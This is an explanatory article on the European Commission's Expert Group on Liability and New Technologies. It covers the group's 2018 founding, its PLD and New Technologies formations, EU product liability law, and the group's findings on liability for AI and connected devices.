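# The European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies: founding, mandate and two formations

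## Why did the Commission want advice on liability for new technologies?

The European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies (the Expert Group) in March 2018 to advise it on who should pay when artificial intelligence (AI), robots and connected devices cause harm. The group had two formations. The PLD Formation advised on the EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985 (the PLD), and the New Technologies Formation (NTF) advised on liability law beyond that directive.

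A Commission expert group only gives advice, which the Commission can follow or ignore. The Commission's staff work in departments called Directorates-General (DGs), each with its own policy field.

### Liability law in outline

Extra-contractual liability is a duty, arising outside any contract between the parties, to compensate for harm. A pedestrian hit by a car has no contract with the driver, so any claim is extra-contractual. Most legal systems start from fault liability, under which defendants pay only if they acted wrongly or carelessly. Strict liability applies even if the defendant was careful, and the victim typically has to show only the harm and its cause. The usual justification is that people who create a risk for their own benefit should pay for the harm it causes.

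The burden of proof determines which party must prove a fact. It often decides the case, because the party with the burden loses if nobody can establish why a machine failed.

In 2018 most liability law was national. The Commission's *Liability for emerging digital technologies* (2018), a staff paper accompanying its AI strategy of April 2018, gives examples from a few countries. In Italy, anyone who carries on a dangerous activity has to prove that they took all appropriate measures to avoid the damage. German law makes the keeper of a car strictly liable. Many countries have similar strict rules for aircraft, nuclear plants or animals, though the details differ. The Expert Group's *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019) names only a few areas besides product liability where the EU had harmonised parts of this law, such as compensation for breaches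 of data protection and competition rules. For cars, EU law required insurance but left liability to each country.

### How the Product Liability Directive worked in 2018

The Product Liability Directive (PLD) was the major exception. An EU directive requires member states to write a set of rules into their own law, and this one, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985), introduced strict liability for producers across the Community. The EU has since adopted Directive (EU) 2024/2853 to replace it, according to *Defective products*, a summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The law described below is the law that applied when the Expert Group was working.

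The PLD defined a "product" as any movable item, including electricity and items built into other items or buildings. The 1985 text excluded unprocessed farm products, but a 1999 amendment added them. The PLD did not cover services. In a case where a hospital bed burned a patient during surgery, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed that the PLD applies to producers and not to service providers who use their products, as the European Commission's *Application of the Council Directive* (2018) recounts.

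The definition of "producer" was deliberately broad, so that victims could easily find someone to sue. It covered the manufacturer of the finished product, the makers of components and raw materials, any firm that put its own name or trade mark on the product, and the importer into the EU. If nobody could identify the producer, the supplier was treated as the producer unless it gave the victim the name of the producer or of its own supplier.

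A product was defective if it lacked the safety that people could rightly expect. Courts had to consider all the circumstances, including how the producer presented the product, what use could reasonably be expected and when it went into circulation. Poor performance alone did not make a product defective, and neither did the later arrival of a better model.

Victims had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between the two, but they could sometimes prove a defect without identifying a specific design or manufacturing fault. The European Commission describes the case of a man who was thrown off a well-maintained, two-year-old motorbike when its front brakes seized. Other bikes of the same type did not have the problem, so the court could infer from the expert evidence that his brakes were defective, and he won. That inference requires other copies of the product that should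 behave the same way, and a device that learns from its surroundings may not have any.

Compensation covered death, personal injury and damage to property other than the defective product, if that property was for private use and the damage exceeded EUR 500. Some countries treated this figure as a threshold and compensated the whole loss once the damage passed it, while France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain deducted it. A loss of EUR 600 could therefore bring EUR 600 in one country and EUR 100 in another. Victims had three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the producer's identity. Their rights ended in any case ten years after the producer put the item into circulation, unless they had already gone to court.

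Producers also had several defences. The most contested was the development risk clause, under which a producer escaped liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation. Member states could remove this defence, as Finland and Luxembourg did for all products and France, Hungary and Spain did for some.

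### Where the new technologies strained the rules

The Commission used the term "emerging digital technologies" for AI, advanced robotics, the Internet of Things (everyday objects with sensors and a network connection) and similar technologies. In its working document, it identified four characteristics that could cause problems for liability law: complexity, autonomy, dependence on data, and openness to changes after sale. It examined these problems mainly through hypothetical cases, because there were no court decisions to draw on.

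Complexity makes it hard to identify what caused the damage. For example, a house might have a smoke detector from one manufacturer, a thermostat from a second, an app from a third firm and an internet connection from a fourth. If a fire breaks out and no alarm reaches the fire brigade, the detector may have malfunctioned, the app may have misread the data, the connection may have dropped, or the system may have switched the detector off to save energy. To claim under the PLD, the homeowner has to prove which part was not working properly. An insurer that pays for the damage and then tries to recover the money faces much the same problem.

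When an autonomous robot causes damage, there may be nobody at fault. Its owner may have maintained it impeccably and installed every update, in which case a claim based on the owner's fault would fail. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2018) describes a dispute over whether such a robot is defective. Manufacturers build these robots to act on their own, so one can argue that not all unforeseen behaviour is a defect, but people buy robots for particular tasks and expect them to perform those tasks safely. A fatal crash in May 2016 hints at how such disputes might be decided. A partly automated Tesla drove under a truck that its sensors had failed to detect. The investigating authority concluded that the system had no specific defect, and noted that Tesla had warned drivers to keep supervising it. If the car had been fully autonomous, there would have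 been no driver to blame.

The distinction between products and services causes problems for technologies that depend on data. In June 2017 an autonomous drone in Britain crashed into a crane that had gone up after the drone's data was programmed. In a case like this, the machine itself may not be defective. But supplying data may count as a service, in which case the PLD does not cover the supplier.

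Finally, software changes after sale, but the PLD assessed a product as of the moment it was put into circulation. A producer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose later. This rule is awkward for a device that receives a faulty update in its third year, perhaps from another company. The European Commission also asked whether a product is defective simply because nobody can update it.

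These problems did not affect all victims equally. Someone hit by a self-driving car could usually claim from its holder under national strict liability rules, backed by compulsory insurance, without having to explain why the car went wrong. In most countries, someone hit by a drone could claim from its operator in the same way. The problems affected people who could claim only under the Product Liability Directive or on the basis of fault, and insurers and operators who paid first and then tried to recover the money from a manufacturer.

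### Pressure to act, 2015 to 2017

The Commission's interest in liability grew out of its industrial policy. Its 2015 Digital Single Market Strategy, a programme to remove barriers to online trade and digital services within the EU, stressed that companies needed legal certainty before they would roll out the Internet of Things. In April 2016, in a paper on digitising European industry, the Commission promised to examine safety and liability for connected devices, robots and automated systems. An evaluation of the Product Liability Directive (PLD) began that June. In January 2017, in "Building a European Data Economy", the Commission said it would assess whether the EU's product liability rules suited these technologies, and that May, in a review of the strategy, it said it would consider adapting the law. Throughout, the Commission was concerned about both victims and investment, because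 firms that cannot estimate their liability may not invest, and customers who doubt that anyone would compensate them may not buy.

On 16 February 2017, the European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), in which it formally asked the Commission to propose a directive on legal questions foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years. The EU treaties allow Parliament to make such a request, but not to compel the Commission to act on it.

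The European Parliament argued that the more autonomous a robot is, the less one can treat it as a tool in somebody's hands. It said existing rules worked where a court could trace the harm to a human who could have foreseen and avoided it, but a court could not use them to identify who had to pay where a robot made its own decisions. Members also thought the PLD was too narrow because, in their view, it covered only manufacturing defects and left the victim to prove the defect and the causal link.

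Parts of this were overstated. The PLD defines a defect by expected safety, which covers more than manufacturing errors. A strict rule such as the one for car keepers identifies who pays without anyone having to trace the cause. The complaint about proof was much better founded, as the evaluation of the PLD later confirmed.

On liability, Parliament asked the Commission for the following:

- an in-depth evaluation of whether to choose strict liability or a "risk management" approach, which would place liability on the person best able to minimise the risk and deal with its effects;
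- a guarantee that, outside cases of property damage, victims would not receive less merely because a non-human agent had caused the harm;
- compulsory insurance for robots, with a fund to compensate victims where no insurance existed;
- a study of other options, among them limited liability for those who paid into a fund and, in the long run, a legal status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots.

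The last idea was one option for study. The same resolution stated that, at least for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human and not a robot.

### The evaluation of the PLD

The Commission published the first evaluation of the PLD on 7 May 2018. It covered the years 2000 to 2016 in all 28 member states at the time. DG GROW, the department for the internal market and industry, led the work, and the consultancy Technopolis carried out the underlying study.

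Lawyers in the member states searched for court cases in whatever databases they could find. The consultants also gathered opinions through a public consultation that drew 113 online replies, a telephone survey of 457 businesses, 61 interviews, and a further survey sent to more than 400 stakeholders, of whom 26 completed it.

The search turned up 798 product liability claims before national courts over the 17 years. The yearly number roughly doubled, from 30 in 2000 to 59 in 2016. Claimants won 476 cases, or about 60%. They lost most often because they could not prove the defect (32% of rejections) or its link to the damage (21%); the development risk clause accounted for only 4%. Raw materials, medicines and vehicles made up about half of the 547 cases that the study sorted by product.

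The Commission also reported how parties resolve such disputes: 46% by direct negotiation, 32% in court, 15% through mediation, arbitration and similar methods, and 7% by other means, such as through an insurer. According to a footnote in its report, these percentages come from replies to the public consultation and are averages across 28 member states. They are not shares of the 798 claims, all of which had gone to court. The consultation received replies from only 16 member states, so the figures are a rough indication at best.

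The study found only one case on emerging digital technologies. A Bulgarian claimant sought about EUR 800 for data lost when an external hard disk failed, but could not prove that the data had been on the disk before the defect appeared, or what the loss had cost him. The case illustrates the burden of proof and the difficulty of fitting data into a law about injury and damaged property. However, it did not involve a product that acts autonomously or learns, and hard disk failures were already familiar in 1985.

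The record could show that people used the PLD for ordinary goods and that their claims tended to fail on proof, but it was too thin to show whether the PLD was coping with AI or failing. There may have been few cases because few AI products were on sale, because companies settled in confidence, or because victims gave up hope of proving anything. The search also had gaps, and for France it missed all first-instance judgments. The European Commission accepted that it could not draw robust conclusions about new technologies and needed to investigate further.

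There were hardly any cases to count, and opinions could not make up for that because they largely followed respondents' interests. Asked whether the PLD needed adapting for products that were hard to fit under it, 26 of 48 consumer respondents said yes, compared with 10 of 40 producers, with another 19 producers undecided. Most member states warned against legislating in haste. The remaining way forward was legal analysis, in which lawyers and other specialists would apply the existing rules to plausible accidents and see where the rules failed.

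The evaluation's findings could have prompted the call for experts, even though the call went out in March, two months before the evaluation was published. The consultants' preliminary results had been the subject of a conference in Brussels in October 2017, and the Commission's departments approved the final study in February 2018.

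## How was the group set up, and which departments ran it?

The Commission opened applications for the Expert Group on 9 March 2018. Under the call, DG GROW managed the PLD Formation alone and the NTF jointly with DG CNECT (digital policy) and DG JUST (justice and consumers). The NTF's 2019 report has DG JUST's name on its cover, so readers may mistake the whole group for a DG JUST body.

### From the call to the first meetings

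The European Commission announced the call for liability experts in a notice mainly about the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which opened for applications the same day. It wanted the liability experts to help it analyse problems with the existing liability framework, and expected the AI group to build on their work. Applications for the AI group closed after a month, on 9 April. Applicants for the liability group had until 30 April, according to *The European Commission has launched a call for experts for a group*, a notice from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers.

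The Commission chose members quickly. The PLD Formation first met on 8 June, less than six weeks after the deadline, according to *Commission expert group discusses reform of the EU Product Liability Directive*, a Freshfields post by a lawyer who attended for the firm. The same day, the University of Vienna announced in *Expert Group on liability and new technologies* (2018) that the Commission had appointed the law professor Christiane Wendehorst to the group. The NTF also first met in June.

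Sources differ on when the group was founded. The Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies dates its founding to March 2018 in its 2019 report. Bertolini and Episcopo (2021) write in *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* that the Commission gave the group its task in May.

The call went out in March, when the group had no members. Digital Watch reported only that the Commission planned to form it, in *European Commission forms experts groups on AI and liability and new technologies*. The group probably already had an entry in the Commission's public register of expert groups, because departments normally have to publish their calls there. Its register number, E03592, comes directly after the AI group's, E03591, which suggests that the Commission registered the two together.

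The May date could refer to the appointments, most of which probably fell between the deadline on 30 April and the first meeting on 8 June. It could also refer to the Commission's report of 7 May on the PLD, in which it told Parliament and the Council that it had launched the group. The law firm Hogan Lovells, writing on JD Supra a year later, used that report to date the creation of the "expert panels". Bertolini and Episcopo cite the register, so they may have taken the month from a date in the group's entry. All of this is consistent with the Commission having launched the group in March, probably filled it in May and convened it in June.

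### The rules for expert groups

The European Commission runs its expert groups under its *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016), numbered C(2016) 3301. The Commission can create a "formal" group by adopting a decision. A single department can set up an "informal" group if the responsible Commissioner and Vice-President agree, along with the Secretariat-General, the Commission's central coordinating department.

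The Expert Group appears to have been informal. In its report, the NTF traced the group's origin to the register entry and the call, and cited no founding decision. If so, a department set the group up with higher-level approval. This would have made little difference to the members, since the same rules on selection, interests and publication apply to formal and informal groups.

The rules may also explain why there was one group instead of two, since departments must try to merge narrow groups in the same policy area. Departments can create sub-groups, which report to the main group, but the articles of the decision do not mention "formations". The NTF published its own report, so in practice the two formations worked more like separate groups that shared a registration.

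Members of expert groups fall into five types:

- Type A: individuals who act independently and in the public interest;
- Type B: individuals who represent an interest that several stakeholders share;
- Type C: organisations, such as companies, associations, universities and law firms;
- Type D: authorities of the member states;
- Type E: other public bodies, such as EU agencies and international organisations.

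The Commission reserved the NTF for independent academics and practitioners (Type A). The PLD Formation had a mixed membership, including member states (Type D) and organisations (Type C). Freshfields, whose lawyer attended on the firm's behalf, was probably one of the organisations.

Public authorities do not have to apply, but everyone else normally applies through a public call, which must stay open for at least four weeks. The call for this group was open for more than seven. Departments are supposed to seek expertise, a geographical spread and a balance of interests, and to aim for at least 40% of each gender in the medium term. Type B and C members must also sign up to the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of lobbyists. Members can claim travel expenses but normally receive no fee.

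Applicants for Type A places are supposed to represent only themselves, so they go through an extra check. They submit a CV and a declaration of interests, a standard form covering anything that might compromise their independence. Declaring an interest does not in itself disqualify them. Officials, normally from the unit that manages the group, assess how large the interest is and how likely it is to influence the applicant's advice. If they find a conflict, they can reject the applicant, exclude them from certain meetings, drafting or votes, or appoint them under Type B to represent an interest openly. Members of the other types do not file declarations because the interests they represent are already known.

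The department that wants the advice therefore also vets the advisers. Publication is the main outside check. Departments must put the declarations of Type A members in the register, along with agendas, minutes and members' submissions, unless an exception in EU law on access to documents applies. They published at least some papers promptly. Freshfields could link to minutes of the PLD Formation before its meeting in September 2018.

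The Commission also controls what a group works on. A group acts when the Commission's departments ask it to, or when its chair asks and the departments agree. It adopts its advice by consensus where possible and otherwise by simple majority, and members who vote against or abstain can attach their reasons. In a later reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission wrote that its departments "remain fully independent" in assessing what experts tell them.

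On 9 January 2020, Dirk Staudenmayer, head of DG JUST's Contract Law Unit, explained the NTF's report to the European Parliament's legal affairs committee. He stressed that the report was not the Commission's official line and that the Commission did not yet have a position, according to *Liability for Artificial Intelligence* by Eurosmart, a digital security industry association.

### The 2022 request for the declarations of interests

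By March 2022 the Commission had closed the group. On 22 March, Greta Rosén Fondahn, a research assistant at the transparency organisation Access Info Europe, asked DG JUST for the declarations of all the group's Type A members. In the published correspondence, *DOIs Members of Expert Group on liability and new technologies* (2022), she cites a statement by the Data Protection Officer that the managing department keeps such declarations for five years after a group closes.

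DG JUST missed its deadline of 12 April. Rosén Fondahn received its reply on 5 May, refusing her request because the forms contain personal data. Under the data protection rules for EU institutions, an outsider who wants personal data must show a need for it that serves a specific purpose in the public interest. If disclosure might harm the legitimate interests of the people concerned, the institution must also weigh the competing interests. Rosén Fondahn had given no purpose in her first request, so DG JUST had some basis for refusing it.

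She supplied one in her appeal to the Secretariat-General on 10 May, with five arguments:

- EU lawmaking takes years, so a group's advice can still influence policy after the group has closed, and the public needs to be able to examine who gave it.
- Disclosure would not harm the experts' legitimate interests, because they knew when they applied that the Commission would publish the forms, and had in effect consented.
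- DG JUST could black out details such as signatures and release the rest.
- The Commission had already published the forms in the register.
- The Secretariat-General had released parts of the declarations from the High-Level Expert Group on AI after that group closed.

The argument about consent is the weakest, because the 2016 decision requires publication where the experts "are" Type A members, which can be read as a duty that ends with the group. The argument from the AI group's case is much harder to answer. The Commission called for members of both groups on the same day and under the same rules. In the AI group's case, the Secretariat-General also relied on court rulings that an institution cannot withhold certain documents if comparable ones are already public.

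The Secretariat-General combined the appeal with four others that Rosén Fondahn had filed about other closed groups, and told her that a single decision would cover all five. The Commission adopted decision C(2022) 5230 on 15 July 2022 and sent it to her a few days later, according to the correspondence in Rosén Fondahn's *DOIs members of HLEG Impact of the Digital Transformation* (2022). That request concerned a group on labour markets, but the decision presumably settled the appeal against DG JUST as well. The covering message did not give the result, and the page for the liability request still lists it as awaiting review, so it is unclear whether she ever received the liability experts' forms. The Commission keeps the forms for five years, a period that will end by March 2027.

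### Which department was in charge?

The evidence for the division between the departments comes from other organisations' notices about the call. CLEPA and Cyberwatching.eu, in *Call for experts for a group on liability and new technologies*, describe the division in almost identical words. Both presumably copied the Commission's text, so they are not independent evidence, but neither had any reason to change it.

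More than one department may have posted the call. *EC Wants to Assemble Experts on New Technology* (2018), in the trade newsletter Product Safety Letter, attributes it to DG JUST alone. But CLEPA linked to a copy in the "growth" section of the Commission's newsroom, which suggests DG GROW posted it too, and DG GROW also published the announcement of 9 March.

The wording of the call also suggests that DG GROW was involved. The newsletter quotes a passage from the call about products with features that were rare or unavailable in the 1980s and the challenges of digitisation, the Internet of Things, AI and cybersecurity. Much of it reappears almost word for word in the Commission's 7 May report on the PLD. DG GROW had led the evaluation behind that report, so its staff probably drafted at least this part of the call.

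DG JUST's role is clearest in the later work of the NTF. Its name is on the report, and one of its heads of unit explained the report to Parliament. It also handled the 2022 request. Rosén Fondahn had addressed that request to DG JUST, but the Commission's departments pass on requests that belong elsewhere. The correspondence in her *DOIs Members of expert groups DG RTD* (2022) shows that when she asked the research department about five groups, it forwarded her questions about two of them to the agency responsible. She sent her request about the labour markets group to the Secretariat-General, and DG CNECT answered it. DG JUST kept the liability request and refused it because of what the forms contained, so it very likely had the forms, as a managing department would.

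DG JUST therefore probably took the lead within the NTF, at least by the time the report came out, although it formally shared the work with DG GROW and DG CNECT. There is no similar evidence that it ran the PLD Formation, which was DG GROW's job under the call.

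## What was each formation asked to do, and how did it work?

The PLD Formation had to examine one directive, while the NTF had to examine liability law as a whole. The two formations discussed several of the same questions, even though their tasks looked clearly separate in the call for experts. They overlapped because it is hard to decide whether a robot's owner should pay without also deciding what its producer owes.

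### The two mandates

According to CLEPA's summary of the call, the PLD Formation would advise the Commission on how the PLD applied to traditional products, new technologies and new societal challenges, so its remit included medicines and other familiar goods as well as AI. Product Safety Letter reported that the work would include updating basic definitions, such as those of product, producer, defect and damage.

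The NTF had to assess the existing liability rules and then help the Commission develop principles for changing EU and national law. The test in the call, quoted in the Expert Group's 2019 report, was whether the rules were still adequate to encourage the uptake of new technologies "by fostering investment stability and users' trust". If the NTF found shortcomings, it could recommend changes that went beyond existing national and EU laws.

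The NTF's mandate limited its recommendations to extra-contractual liability, so it could not propose changes to what buyers can claim from sellers under a contract. The mandate also excluded safety rules and technical standards, which govern how firms design and test products.

The European Commission set out more detailed questions in its working document of April 2018. Those about the PLD, which it assigned to the PLD Formation, followed the directive's own concepts:

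- Product: does the term cover software, whether built into a device or supplied separately?
- Producer: how much control does a producer keep over the features of a connected product, and can it be liable for features it no longer controls?
- Defect: how can anyone tell whether the product caused the damage, or something connected to it?
- Damage: should the PLD still cover property only if it is for private use, and should it deal with breaches of privacy and cybersecurity?
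- Exemptions: should the development risk clause and the EUR 500 threshold remain?

The Commission treated one point as settled. Nobody at EU level, it wrote, contested that producers should be strictly liable.

The questions for the NTF were more open. The most basic was whether liability for AI systems should depend on fault. The European Commission compared AI with animals, which also behave unpredictably and whose keepers are liable in many countries. It also considered rules that let a building's owner avoid liability by proving proper maintenance, but these would work badly for robots that can cause damage even with perfect care.

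Hacking raised a different problem, because victims can rarely identify the attacker and may get nothing unless somebody else has to pay. But an operator or producer would then be paying for a stranger's wrongdoing, and the Commission thought that any such liability would need a defence for those who had taken all due care. It also asked who should bear the burden of proof, whether victims should be compensated for purely financial or non-material losses, whether to cap liability, whether to make insurance compulsory, and how a party that had paid a victim could recover the money from others. Any new rules could either cover all technologies or be separate for each sector.

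The two lists overlapped from the start, as both include the burden of proof. The passage on recovering money from others also depends on the Product Liability Directive, because an owner who has paid a victim must prove a defect to recover the money from the producer.

### The smart-home fire under both mandates

The smart-home fire in the European Commission's working document shows how the division was meant to work. In the example, the app has switched off the smoke detector and the fire spreads to the neighbour's house. Two shops sold the detector and the thermostat.

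The PLD Formation's questions concern the makers. One is whether the app, if the homeowner downloaded it separately, is a product or a service outside the PLD. The detector may also be defective because it allowed an outside app to switch it off. The Commission made this argument about the seller's liability under the sales contract, but it could equally support a claim that the detector lacked the safety people can expect. The formation also had to consider whether a faulty update should count as a defect even though it arrives after the product has gone into circulation.

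The neighbour would generally have to prove that the homeowner did something wrong, and a homeowner who bought decent equipment and installed every update probably did not. The NTF's first question is whether that homeowner should be liable anyway. The second is who has to prove which part failed if the neighbour sues the firms instead. The third is from whom a fire insurer can recover the money if it pays for the damage and takes over the homeowner's claims.

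Neither mandate covered the homeowner's contract claims against the shops and the app provider, although these may be the easiest claims to bring. They would rarely help the neighbour. Some countries, including Germany, Austria and Greece, let outsiders rely on a contract, but according to the Expert Group, these outsiders must be foreseeably close to the customer, as family members and guests are.

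On the homeowner's liability, the NTF concluded that smart-home appliances are typically not suitable for strict liability. It wanted to reserve strict liability for technologies that can typically cause significant harm, which for the time being meant mainly things that move in public spaces, such as vehicles and drones. In their 2021 critique of the report, Bertolini and Episcopo objected with almost the same example, in which a smart-home application burns down a house and kills the people inside, including guests who had never accepted the risk.

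The objection is a good one, and the neighbour's position strengthens it. The NTF excluded surgical and factory robots from strict liability partly because the people near them have other protection, such as a contract with the hospital or a workers' compensation scheme. The neighbour has neither, and would have to prove fault or sue the firms.

The NTF did more for victims who sue the firms. It kept the general rule that victims must prove what caused their harm, but proposed an exception for firms that cooperate closely enough to form a "commercial and technological unit". To illustrate this, the NTF adapted the Commission's smart-home example, replacing the fire with a burglary in which the alarm system fails to alert the police. Contracts link the maker of the alarm, the producer of the smart-home equipment and the provider of the software platform. If the homeowner can show that the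 fault lay with at least one of these three, and not with the installer or an outside cause, each of them would be liable for the whole loss. The internet provider is not part of the unit unless the firms sold its connection as part of a package.

One reason for the exception was that a single manufacturer used to make the whole alarm, so the victim knew whom to sue. Another was that firms might otherwise split their systems into separate parts to make the cause harder to trace.

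The same idea applies to claims among the liable parties. Normally, a party that has paid the victim can claim from each other liable party only that party's share. Members of a unit would instead owe their combined share jointly. Suppose the loss is EUR 100,000, and the installer is responsible for 20% and the three linked firms for 80%. If the installer had paid the homeowner in full, it could demand the whole EUR 80,000 from any one of the three firms, which would then have to settle with the other two.

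### Who the members were

The PLD Formation included governments, organisations and private experts, according to Freshfields. The governments were from the EU and the European Free Trade Association, whose members are Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland.

The NTF had 16 members, all individuals. The annex to the report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies gives their countries:

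| Country in the annex | Members |
|---|---|
| Austria | 2 |
| Germany | 2 |
| Austria and Germany | 1 |
| Italy | 2 |
| Poland | 2 |
| United Kingdom and United States | 1 |
| Czech Republic, Denmark, France, Greece, Ireland, Spain | 1 each |

Judging by first names, half the members were women, above the Commission's 40% target. The members came from only 11 of the then 28 member states, and almost a third were from Austria or Germany. This could have been a weakness in a group that had to compare national laws, but the report also draws on the law of countries without a member, such as Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Hungary.

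Some NTF members specialised in product liability, the PLD Formation's subject. Piotr Machnikowski, for example, had edited a 2016 book on European product liability and new technologies, which the NTF cites on the PLD's difficulties. The NTF also had two observers from the PLD Formation, the law firm Cooley (UK) LLP and the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid. As organisations, they could not be full members, but as observers they could follow the NTF's work and presumably tell it what the PLD Formation was discussing.

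### Meetings and papers

The NTF met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019. It first met in June and then, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells on JD Supra, every month from September.

Several of these meetings lasted two days. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers whose president, Christiane Wendehorst, was a member of the NTF, posted short notices about them. In October 2018, members spent the first day mainly on national laws and the second on blockchain, a shared digital ledger, according to the institute. By early 2019 they were discussing their own drafts. The institute's *Wendehorst at the EC Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies* (2019) mentions drafts on insurance and cybersecurity in January and on redress and damages in February, as well as a January presentation by a DG CNECT official on the EU's cybersecurity framework. In March a drafting committee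 that included Wendehorst presented the structure of the final report, according to the institute's *ELI President Contributes to the Output of the European Commission's Expert Group* (2019).

The NTF studied six use cases with the help of technical experts:

- autonomous cars;
- smart homes;
- blockchain and similar ledgers;
- autonomous healthcare applications;
- algorithmic decisions in finance and other sectors;
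- drones.

Its members also wrote papers on legal concepts such as causation, damage and insurance, Hogan Lovells reported on JD Supra. Most chapters of the final report deal with such legal questions, which arise for many technologies. The use cases appear mainly in a short survey of current law and in some of the 27 illustrations.

Bertolini and Episcopo thought lawmakers should deal with each class of technology separately, because a trading algorithm, a medical tool and a delivery robot have too little in common for one set of liability rules. The NTF itself had warned against a single solution for all risks, but the Commission had asked for principles that could guide changes to the law in general. The two scholars accepted that the NTF had been faithful to its mandate, which they called "dauntingly indeterminate", so their criticism is at least as much of the Commission's instructions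 as of the NTF's work.

The NTF had more freedom to decide what counted as a shortcoming. The call had stressed investment and trust, but the NTF asked whether losses fell on the right party, whether victims of new technologies received less than victims of comparable human errors or older machines, and whether going to court was too difficult or expensive. It discussed investment more briefly, arguing that strict liability might discourage research but that leaving liability unresolved would discourage it more.

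The PLD Formation met less often, four times by mid-2019. The Freshfields post dates its first meeting to 8 June 2018 but later refers to the minutes of "the July meeting". The post describes only the June meeting and gives 18 September as the date of the next one, so "July" is more likely a slip than a reference to a second meeting. Four meetings in a year would fit either reading, and neither casts doubt on the 8 June date.

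According to the minutes, members discussed who should be liable for a 3D-printed product: the person who printed it, the maker or importer of the printer, or the supplier of the design. Some participants suggested joint liability along the supply chain. Members also discussed older industries, including whether courts should weigh a medicine's benefits against its side effects when deciding whether it is defective, and whether patients should have 20 years to claim instead of ten. Other topics included the development risk clause, compensation for financial losses and breaches of privacy, and whether to ease the burden of proof for consumers.

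The immediate task was narrower than this agenda. The Commission wanted help with the guidance it was drafting over the summer on the existing PLD. As the Freshfields lawyer pointed out, guidance cannot change the burden of proof or the ten-year limit, because both are in the directive, which only new legislation can alter.

This problem may explain why the PLD Formation worked on two papers. The first was a preliminary concept paper for the guidance, arranged by concept (product, producer, defect, damage, causation and defences). The Commission sent members several versions and amended them in response to comments. The second paper summarised issues that the guidance would not cover because the experts could not agree on them. Hogan Lovells, which described both papers on JD Supra, had contributed views to the discussions. The second paper seems likely to have covered the development risk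 clause and the burden of proof, since changing either would shift costs between producers and consumers.

NTF members drafted their own papers and report, while the PLD Formation commented on documents that the Commission had drafted. This helps explain why the NTF could publish firm recommendations under its own name. The NTF was also smaller, and its members did not represent governments or industries.

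### Where the mandates overlapped

Some of those recommendations concerned the PLD Formation's subject. Findings 13 to 15 of the report by the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies deal with the strict liability of producers:

- Finding 13: producers should be liable for defective products and components in digital as well as physical form.
- Finding 14: they should be liable for defects that appear after the product goes on the market, as long as they still control updates, and the development risk clause should not protect them.
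- Finding 15: once victims have proved that the technology caused the harm, the producer should have to prove that it was not defective, if proving a defect would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for them.

These findings answer the PLD Formation's two questions about the smart-home fire. The app would be covered, and a faulty update would count as a defect if the producer had supplied or approved it. So would a missing update that the producer had a duty to provide. The NTF's explanation of its finding on the development risk defence is narrower than the finding itself. It would remove the defence only where the producer could predict that unforeseen developments might occur, though this is probably true of most products that learn.

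The NTF had good reason to examine these matters. The call required it to assess existing liability schemes, and the PLD was the main one at EU level. The NTF also needed the answers for its own questions. For instance, it could not decide whether the owner of a self-driving car should be strictly liable without considering when the manufacturer would have to pay.

The NTF came closer to breaching the limit on safety rules and technical standards when it proposed that producers should have to build logging into their products where appropriate and proportionate. This resembles a technical requirement, but its purpose was to help courts establish what had happened. If the logs were missing, or the victim could not get reasonable access to them, the court would presume the point the victim needed them to prove, unless the defendant disproved it. The NTF also wanted a breach of safety rules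 to shift the burden of proof, but it did not propose what those rules should contain.

The overlap caused more difficulty where the NTF proposed new liability for operators, meaning those who control the risk of using a technology and benefit from its use. Bertolini and Episcopo argued that the NTF had not explained how this liability would fit with that of producers under the PLD. After a crash, the victim of a self-driving car might have claims against its producer, its owner, its driver and a company providing services to it remotely. Sorting out their responsibilities would make litigation more expensive. Victims might also sue the weakest party, such as the owner, who might lack the money to pursue the producer afterwards. Bertolini and Episcopo wanted the law to identify one party for victims to sue first.

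Under finding 6 of the NTF's report, fault liability, strict liability for risks and producers' liability should continue to coexist. Where they overlap, the victim can usually claim the full amount from any liable party, which can then recover the others' shares. In the NTF's example, an operator compensates the victim of a self-driving car, then recovers some or all of the cost from the producer because the car was defective. The NTF also proposed that if there were two operators, only the one with more control over the risk would be strictly liable, and that legislation would ideally specify in advance which one that was.

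So Bertolini and Episcopo went too far in saying that the NTF did not explain how the regimes would coexist, but they were right that its proposals would not make claims simple. Without such legislation, victims would have to work out which operator had more control. Operators could also struggle to recover from producers because they would need to show a defect, as the European Commission had warned in 2018. Finding 15 might help operators, but the NTF justified it by the difficulties victims face and did not say clearly whether an operator or insurer that had already paid could also rely on it.

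## How did the group fit into the 2018 AI strategy, and what became of its tasks?

The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, almost seven weeks after the call for experts and five days before applications closed, so the group had no members yet. The Commission promised guidance on interpreting the Product Liability Directive and a report on gaps in the safety and liability rules, both by mid-2019. The group was to help with both. The Commission never finished the guidance, and it published the report in February 2020.

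### Liability in the strategy

The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) set out three aims: to increase investment in AI and its use across the economy, to prepare people for changes in work, and to ensure an appropriate ethical and legal framework. The investment target was at least EUR 20 billion of public and private money by the end of 2020. Liability came under the legal framework, in a short passage that also covered product safety.

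In that passage, the Commission wrote that robots and connected products might act in ways nobody had envisaged when they first went into operation. It was assessing whether safety rules and EU and national liability rules were adequate. An expert group would help it analyse these challenges further. The strategy mentions the group only in that one sentence, with a footnote linking to the "just" section of the Commission's newsroom, so DG JUST probably posted a copy of the call, as DG GROW did.

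The Commission was already planning the strategy when it called for experts to join the group, although the strategy did not create the group. In its call for the High-Level Expert Group on AI, published the same day, the Commission announced a "comprehensive European initiative on AI in the coming months".

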